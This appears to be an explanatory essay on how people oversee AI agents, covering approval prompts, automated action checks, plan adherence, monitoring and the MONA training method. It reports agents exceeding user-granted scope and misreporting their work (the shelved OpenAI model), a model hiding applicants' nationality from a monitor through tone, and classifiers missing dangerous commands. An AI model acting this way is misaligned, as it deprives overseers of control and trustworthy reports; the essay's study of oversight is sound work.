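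Agents that ask questions tend to ask them too late to benefit fully. When GPT-5.2 asked for clarification, its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came halfway through. A person can avoid this delay by stating the goal clearly before planning begins.

Plan approval should be almost as good a time to correct the goal as the original request, since the agent has not yet acted. It also lets the user see a misunderstanding they would not have thought to prevent when writing the request. However, the editing experiments showed that people sometimes spoil a sound plan. Someone reviewing a plan to use calendar quarters may notice that mistake, but can't yet see that the agent will copy a figure incorrectly.

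That second kind of mistake may become visible just before an irreversible action. The interval formula doesn't apply here because it treats an error as lost time, and more time won't recover a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before such actions, however accurate the agent is. This would be demanding in the simulated shop, where supervisors faced an average of 17 such actions per run. A model can examine all of them, but that is a lot for a person to read for a single job.

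A person who intervenes after the result has the most evidence and can choose between complete alternatives. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that, with a perfect judge, choosing the better of two finished runs on HotPotQA would raise success by 6.7 to 11 points, while interrupting only the runs that would fail would raise it by 4 to 7.7. Choosing afterwards can't disrupt a successful run, but it doubles the agent's work. It also requires results that the person can discard, which is possible with two drafts of an answer but not with two refunds already paid to a customer.

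## Do people notice what is wrong when asked to approve?

An approval request lets people stop a mistake only if they notice it, and they often don't. In one large test, professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command about six times out of seven. People reject plans much more often than single actions, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but the rejection rates alone don't prove it.

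### Why do people reject more plans than commands?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval but only 3 per cent of its approval prompts.

The 97 per cent approval rate, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex, is weak evidence of that. Many users may do so, but most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99 per cent, only one percentage point fewer than a user who approved everything without reading it.

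The 39 per cent is ambiguous too. A user may reject a sound plan because reading it gave them a better idea, and this wastes little work because the agent has not started. Users may also misjudge which plans to reject, since people in the editing experiments trusted faulty plans about as often as correct ones. Still, it is hard to ask for changes to a plan without reading some of it, so the figure is reasonable evidence that many users do read the plans.

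People also have more reason to read plans carefully than to read prompts carefully. Reading a request, like answering an agent's question, is worthwhile if it saves more time on average than it takes, but the reader must also notice the fault. Suppose that a prompt takes 10 seconds to read, that one in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a reader notices half of the dangerous ones. Reading prompts then saves time on average only if a dangerous command would waste more than 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. If a plan takes two minutes to read, three plans in ten need changing, and the reader again notices half of the faults, reading plans saves time whenever a bad one would waste more than about 13 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sensible person might study plans and skim prompts. Skimming is dangerous because a few commands, such as one that deletes a company's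 database, do far more than five hours' damage, and the user can't identify them without reading the prompts.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Requests to approve a file edit or a plan tend to give the user more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code in the script. Of the 290 incident reports analysed in that paper, 31 involved uninformative approval prompts and 80 involved actions that ran under automatic approval.

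Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approve actions without checking them closely. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Only 34 per cent gave their agent a high degree of autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any of 11 activities, compared with 53 per cent for testing. Yet 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, as did 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review can't make up for inattentive approval, because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

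### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, an automated check that uses a language model to allow or block an agent's actions.

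| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The published figures include the totals and the counts for both kinds of disagreement between the tester and the check, and the other two counts are calculated by subtraction. A second reviewer is most useful for noticing what the first misses, but testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent.

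Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with repeated approval wearing down attention. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through quickly may also get through the most prompts, so part of the fall may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

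The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most Claude Code plans. The testers' own code was not at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own files were in danger might look harder, although knowing about the evaluation should, if anything, have made the testers more careful. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the check blocks harmless ones, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

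An earlier engineering account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. Auto mode lets the agent read files and make edits inside the project folder without a check. A fast filter examines every other action, and a slower reasoning stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to allow something it should block. In a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

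The check did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing about nine (17 per cent). In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check's main weakness is therefore judging what the user meant, which the user knows better than anyone. Anthropic writes that the check is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

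Outside testing has been limited. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the check with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after the engineers strengthened it. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on the August results, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But Willison points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that the check let through, and wants more independent confirmation. One worry is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a second package that steals data, because the command to fetch it would look ordinary to a person or a model.

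### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade them again on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

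This evidence is useful because it comes from people doing their own work, but the percentages depend on which sessions the software flagged. Suppose 63 out of 100,000 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, and the software flagged all of them. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,600 automatic ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though harm was equally common in both modes. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the risks of their work.

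Manual mode also did not guarantee that a person saw every command. By June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The comparison may therefore partly reflect these rules rather than people reading prompts badly.

### Can people do better?

Human review did better in the closest thing to an independent test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went further than anyone had asked, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent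 of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

For a second group, a model approved eight of the actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, so cutting prompts by almost half did not make people better at spotting the bad actions. A third group set standing rules beforehand, but chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of them, which left most decisions for later. They blocked only about 40 per cent. Not every approval was necessarily a lapse, since 30 of 34 people in the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have wanted the help.

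Whether people notice a problem depends heavily on what the approval prompt displays. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

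The table sets the results beside those of the other two experiments.

| Experiment and display | Faulty requests | Faults people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary command prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, plain description of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details of the action | 6 of 12 | 56.7% |
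| Hossain and colleagues, user's instructions and full history | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, the same facts with a summary of the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The short description left out the user's original restriction, so some of those participants had no way to judge the requests they approved. Most of the improvement came from adding the missing facts. Summarising the consequence may have helped further, but that last gain could be due to chance. However, the median decision took 33.2 seconds with the summary instead of 16.3, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

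People were worst at noticing faults in the experiments where faults were rarest. Rarity is a likely cause, because someone who has just refused a bad request has a reason to read the next one, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Dangerous commands are probably even rarer in ordinary use than in Anthropic's test.

An experiment on reviewing finished code suggests that this alertness fades quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes wrong. When the fault was hidden and the code passed the available checks, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

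Participants in that study could read the code, run it and question the agent, so they were much more involved than someone clicking "approve". In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the hidden fault and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6 per cent of the 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them.

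### From approving each step to watching

Many people respond to frequent approval prompts by supervising agents differently. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about these prompts. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during the work.

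Usage data show the same change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

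These trends are consistent because someone who approves each edit can redirect the agent by refusing the next one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not given up oversight. It advises governments against requiring human approval of every action because this could add friction without making anyone safer.

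The rise in interruptions may not mean that experienced users supervise better. They may set harder tasks, which need more correction. Their turns may also contain more actions, which gives them more chances to interrupt. In the coding sessions described earlier, experts got about 12 actions per prompt and novices about 5. If experience has a similar effect, experienced users' 9 interruptions per 100 turns would come to 0.75 per 100 actions, compared with 1 per 100 for beginners. The data also can't show how many mistakes users missed.

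People mostly interrupt to correct the agent's course. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. Watching may therefore work better for catching misunderstandings than for preventing sudden harm, since a destructive command can finish before anyone reacts. Watching is also harder when one person runs several agents, and people who take no part in the execution may be less ready to take over.

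The three arrangements are therefore a poor guide to how much control a person has. If someone approves every command without reading it, the agent is in effect working alone, even if the work is nominally interleaved. An unattended agent with a good automated check may be less likely to delete the wrong files than an agent supervised this way. Writing the plan gives a person influence over the goal, but doesn't make them more attentive to the fiftieth request for approval.

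More requests for attention therefore don't guarantee more control, and Yan's experiment shows that simply asking less often doesn't help either. It seems to matter more where the request comes and whether the person can see why it needs a decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting the ones that occurred. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

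Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt its user about 8 times in 1,000 actions, which leaves time to explain what each action would do.

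## Does an approved plan bind what the model then does?

People seem to read plans more closely than single commands, but approving a plan gives them control only if the agent then carries it out. Suppose someone approves a plan to compare two language models by checking the connection to the service that runs them, scoring 500 answers from each and naming the winner. After approval, the agent may still drop part of the plan and score only 200 answers. It may follow the wording but miss the purpose, for example by running a connection check that passes only because the program reads a reply saved the day before. It may also have to decide something the plan left open, such as whether a blank answer counts as wrong, and its choice may reverse the ranking.

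### How often do agents keep to a plan they have declared?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* measures the simplest of these failures. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each chose a type of plan and wrote one. A general executor then worked one action at a time with the plan in view, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every declared step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

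In the headline results, the models kept the declared structure in only 22 to 45 per cent of runs on household chores (ALFWorld), recorded website tasks (Mind2Web) and real software faults (SWE-bench Verified), but the detailed results include a lower figure of 12 per cent for Gemma on SWE-bench. On WebArena's working websites, the models kept the structure in 42 to 68 per cent of runs.

Longer plans were less likely to be kept intact. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept 73 per cent of its shortest plans intact, 31 per cent of those with six or seven steps and 6 per cent of those with more than ten. Some of this fall occurs because each extra step is another chance to deviate. An agent that keeps each step 85 per cent of the time would keep all of an eleven-step plan only 17 per cent of the time. An agent that breaks a plan may therefore still have followed most of it. But if someone approved the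 plan because it included a safety check, the missing step may be that check.

The exact shares are uncertain because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only weakly (κ = 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The program agreed with them about as weakly, at 0.31 and 0.34. Someone who wants to hold an agent to its plan may have the same difficulty.

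### Putting the plan into the program

The researchers then moved the plan out of the model's instructions and into the software that runs the model. The model still chooses one of four types of plan, and a fixed rule sends the task to an executor built for that type:

- For a fixed plan, the executor works through the steps in order and never revises them.
- For a sequential plan, it carries out one step, looks at the result and may revise the remaining steps.
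- For a hierarchical plan, a coordinator divides the task into subgoals and gives each to a worker.
- For a search plan, the model writes several plans, the executor carries out each one separately, and a judge picks the best result.

The agent can't skip ahead, because the software controls which step comes next, but it can still run out of time before finishing the plan. On ALFWorld, the models completed every part of their hierarchical plans in 30 to 41 per cent of tasks, and every step of their fixed plans in 54 to 73 per cent.

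The table shows DeepSeek's success rates.

| How DeepSeek worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% | 5.8% |
| Plan in view, general executor | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% | 3.8% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 4.8% |
| Type chosen by the model, enforced | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% | 5.1% |
| Best single type, enforced | 91.8% (search) | 44.2% (hierarchical) | 58.0% (search) | 5.7% (search) |

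The largest gains, from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench, came from the best single type of plan, which the researchers found by trying all four types on every task. When DeepSeek chose the type itself, the rates were 72 and 41.5 per cent. Search also gets several attempts, an advantage unrelated to whether the model follows the plan. When the researchers gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge, search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, depending on the model. But several attempts help a user only if the failed ones can be discarded, which rules out most work that sends emails or moves money.

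Enforcing a fixed plan is the closest match to the case where a person approves a list of steps and expects exactly those steps. Compared with leaving the plan to the general executor, scores were about 8 points higher on ALFWorld and 1 point higher on SWE-bench, but 10 points lower on WebArena. The comparison is imperfect because the general executor received plans of all types. Most of the improvement seems to come from executors that can revise, delegate or try again, so holding the model strictly to the approved plan may sometimes prevent a successful result.

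### Would the agent have done the same without the plan?

An agent that does what a plan describes might have done the same without it. In *The Default Trap*, Li and colleagues tested for this with the paired plans mentioned earlier, which differ only in which of two useful records they put first. In one of the 160 tasks, a shop's customer wants to change one order and cancel another, and the agent has to look at both. For each pair, they ran the task twice with each plan and once without a plan, and stopped each run when the agent read one of the records or did something else that ended the test.

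With the model GPT-5.6 Luna on the shop tasks, the agent read record A first in 90.9 per cent of runs when the plan put A first, in 84.9 per cent without a plan, and in 0.3 per cent when the plan put B first. The effect of switching plans is the sum of two differences:

P(A | plan A) − P(A | plan B) = [P(A | plan A) − P(A | no plan)] + [P(A | no plan) − P(A | plan B)]

In percentage points, this is 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6. A researcher who tested the plan by deleting it would see only the 6 points and might conclude that the model barely responds to plans. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap. Users can more easily make the reverse mistake of assuming that their approval controls the agent. A user who approves plan A and watches the agent follow it has learned almost nothing about that control, because the agent would probably have read A first anyway. A better test is a plan that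 differs from what the agent usually does.

When a plan leaves a choice open, the model's default may depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the list of orders or flight reservations that the agent saw. Without a plan, the share of Luna's shop runs that began with A fell from 96.7 per cent to zero. Across three models and two kinds of customer service, the fall was between 63 and 98 percentage points. When there was a plan, it determined the choice almost completely in either order.

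In customer-service tasks, a single sentence stating which record to read first shifted the choice by 87 to 100 points, about as much as the full plan did. For one model, in one direction, the full plan shifted it 10 points less than the sentence did.

These results do not necessarily contradict the many broken plans in the previous study, because the experiments used different models and measured different things. Li and colleagues recorded an early choice, made soon after the model had read the plan. A plan may strongly influence that choice but have little effect on the tenth. Even early choices did not always follow the plan. In a separate set of tasks involving travel, messages, email and banking, switching plans moved the choice by only 60 to 69 points for the two models tested. In one of these tasks, the agent asked for hotels' prices first in all five runs, including the two in which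 the plan put ratings first.

Li and colleagues also let agents finish some of the tasks. On 12 tasks from that second set, Gemini 3.8 Flash always succeeded without a plan, but only 81 or 86 per cent of the time with one. The sample is too small to show that plans generally lower the model's success rate. On airline tasks, the same model used about 50 per cent more tokens with a plan and succeeded 31 or 33 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent without one.

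### Decisions that the plan left open

When a plan leaves something open, the agent has to make a decision that the user never saw. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model could find such decisions for the user to check. The blank answers and the saved reply in the opening example are based on their cases.

In one test, the researchers deleted several requirements from each of 100 descriptions of software projects but left the finished code unchanged. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer specified. In another, they kept the description and made five changes to each of 100 programs, such as accepting answers of similar meaning where the description required an exact match. Every change passed the program's existing tests. In a third test, the monitor read real coding sessions up to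 the point where the user objected to something, such as a clean-up that would delete saved data, and had to identify the decision that caused the objection.

The monitors often failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the eight models scored between 0.13 and 0.69 for explaining what the hidden changes did. In the real sessions, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of cases.

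Sun and colleagues tried to improve this by organising the evidence before the monitor reads it. An ordinary program, not a language model, groups the session record into units that contain a request, the agent's actions and its reply. For a code repository, the units instead contain a condition, an operation and its result. Each unit links to the original text. With the evidence organised this way, the monitors found a correct piece of evidence in 37 to 61 per cent of the real sessions. Their explanations of the hidden changes scored only slightly higher than before, between 0.16 and 0.73, so finding the relevant lines was only part of the difficulty.

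The researchers also built the map into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and added reviews at three points. Before starting, the agent checks whether the plan leaves open a choice that could substantially change the work. One plan mentioned both accuracy and recall but didn't say which to optimise, so Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. During the work, the agent checks whether it has departed from the plan. In one case, Codex had responded to a failure by switching to a simpler way of running an experiment, which also changed how the random numbers were set for each problem. It told the user and restored the original settings. At the end, the agent checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In one run, a new method had beaten an old one, but the two had unequal search budgets, so Codex reported that the method itself might not explain the gain.

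Without the reviews, Codex disclosed none of the main problems in the five test cases. This shows that the reviews can work, but not how often they would interrupt a user for no reason, since the cases were chosen because they contained a problem.

### When the agent's own account is unreliable

Reviews like these depend partly on the agent reporting honestly what it has done. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had trouble doing so. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

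In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports for the Wall Street Journal that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with a task without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done.

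Because of these faults, a user who approves a limited task can't rely on the agent to stay within the limit, or on its summary to reveal that it went further. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was no better at respecting the user's limits. This was OpenAI's own judgement of a model it never released, and outsiders can't easily check how often the faults occurred. The case is still a reason to keep records and limits in software that the agent can't change.

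### Approving limits instead of steps

A person can approve a set of limits, or envelope, within which the agent may choose its own steps, and have software refuse anything outside it. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tried this in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto. The task was to find which of six oxidants, and how much of it, produced the most of an orange-type dye compound from a simpler chemical. People prepared a plate with 28 wells, each holding a different mixture or a control. The agent chose which well to measure next with an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals.

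The agent drafted the limits, and a researcher approved them once. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument's method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements, but it could not operate the instrument directly. Each request passed through checks on the laboratory's server and on the computer that controls the instrument, and the agent received the reason for any refusal.

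The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. In one, the agent tried to make a measurement before the researcher had given it permission to act. In two others, it tried to create a second set of limits for the same experiment. The other nine had practical causes, such as a well already being in the queue or another session using the instrument. The envelope also meant that the researcher had to pay much less attention. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

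The weak point was a change by the researcher that bypassed the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign's record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, but the 11 that the agent had made before it began did not count toward the limit. Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop.

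An envelope can prevent forbidden actions without anyone foreseeing each step, but it can't ensure that the agent understands the purpose. Some of the oxidants in this experiment used up nearly all the starting chemical but produced little dye. An agent that ranked them by how much of the chemical they used up would have chosen badly, and could have done so while keeping all its measurements within the limits. The agent in the experiment avoided this mistake, and chemists confirmed its reading of the data.

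The limits can also affect the plan itself. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements with different injection budgets. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well only at the 21st. This was a single run, but it suggests that a generous limit may lead an agent to search less selectively.

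### Using approval to train the model

Software limits leave the model's own tendencies unchanged. Developers can also use approval during training, so that the model has less reason to develop plans its overseer would not understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method from Google DeepMind, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. Training favours the action that maximises

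r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are rewards for later steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An early action can therefore pay off because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if it does so by misleading whoever gives the reward. MONA removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

r₁ + a₁

The approval a₁ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

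In one experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

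With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described an English applicant with the same figures as having very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost no problems, with penalties below 0.002 out of 1, yet the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

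The short horizon seems to have mattered more here than the monitor. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in its tone. The basis for the overseer's approval also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, the hidden signals returned, because a misleading summary again led to a higher reward. For MONA to work, the overseer must judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out.

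Under MONA, the model still has an incentive to make a single step look better than it is, which matters because people often fail to spot dangerous actions. MONA also doesn't make a model follow a plan that a user has approved. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, far fewer than most agents take.

The method also makes a model less capable, because the model can't learn a good strategy from its results if the overseer sees no value in the steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who rated each move in advance would probably have rated it poorly, so a program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the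 systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They developed it for future models whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably. For those models, it may be worth giving up some unexpected successes to avoid harmful strategies that nobody would notice.

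## What do the arrangements yield in mathematics and scientific research?

In research nobody knows the answer beforehand, so an overseer has little to compare a plan with, as the experts' first verdict on "Move 37" showed. A project also involves choosing a problem, proposing an approach, doing the work and checking the result, and people and models can divide these jobs in many ways. In the best-known mathematical cases of 2026, people chose famous problems and models did much of the rest. In machine-learning research, where no program can certify that a paper is good, the evidence is older and slightly favours human involvement.

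### OpenAI's agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and describes how the company's agents found the proof.

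On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents worked in groups whose members could message each other, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Staff told some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

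They also gave the agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. Nearly 100 agents found a singularity in these equations, without any outside force, in about 50 hours. In response, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and shared these with the agents. The group of about 10,000 agents that succeeded had received this guidance.

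The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents planned and carried out the mathematics while people decided where to direct the effort. Staff intervened by moving agents to Navier–Stokes, and they could time this well because the Euler result had just shown them which problem was promising. OpenAI reports no second search without this redirection, so the agents might have failed without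 it or only taken longer.

There is a dispute over who proposed the approach. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster had released their own result, a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) traced their approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, and the existing flow amplifies each new correction until that correction dominates the flow.

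According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but can't rule it out. Readers can't tell from a finished proof whether a model reached an idea independently or learned it from someone's earlier work.

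### The proof without an outside force

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a singularity can also form when no outside force acts on the fluid. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says that the pair used AI heavily and followed a strategy that mathematicians had expected might work. The strategy is to compute an approximate flow that keeps repeating its own pattern at smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

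A simplified example shows why such a pattern leads to a singularity. Suppose that each stage of the flow is a copy of the previous one at half the size and twice the speed, and lasts a quarter as long. If the first stage lasts a time T, infinitely many stages take only

T × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4T/3

The speed therefore doubles infinitely many times before the time 4T/3.

This project is closer to interleaved work than OpenAI's was, since two experts worked with models on a strategy already known in their field. But "heavy AI usage" is too vague a description to tell which steps came from the experts and which from the models, so we can't determine which human contributions were decisive.

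Tao ranks the November results by how well people have "digested" them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have written a readable proof for the Euler equations without an outside force. The strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof is clear, but the paper still needs to be written properly. Alpöge also used an internal model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. That proof exists only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians had barely begun to work out its strategy when Tao wrote.

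All three have Lean versions, so they differ less in certainty than in how much other mathematicians can learn from them. According to the summary in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), Tao warned on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that a company might solve a problem by running the whole search in private with enormous computing power, and add almost nothing to mathematics.

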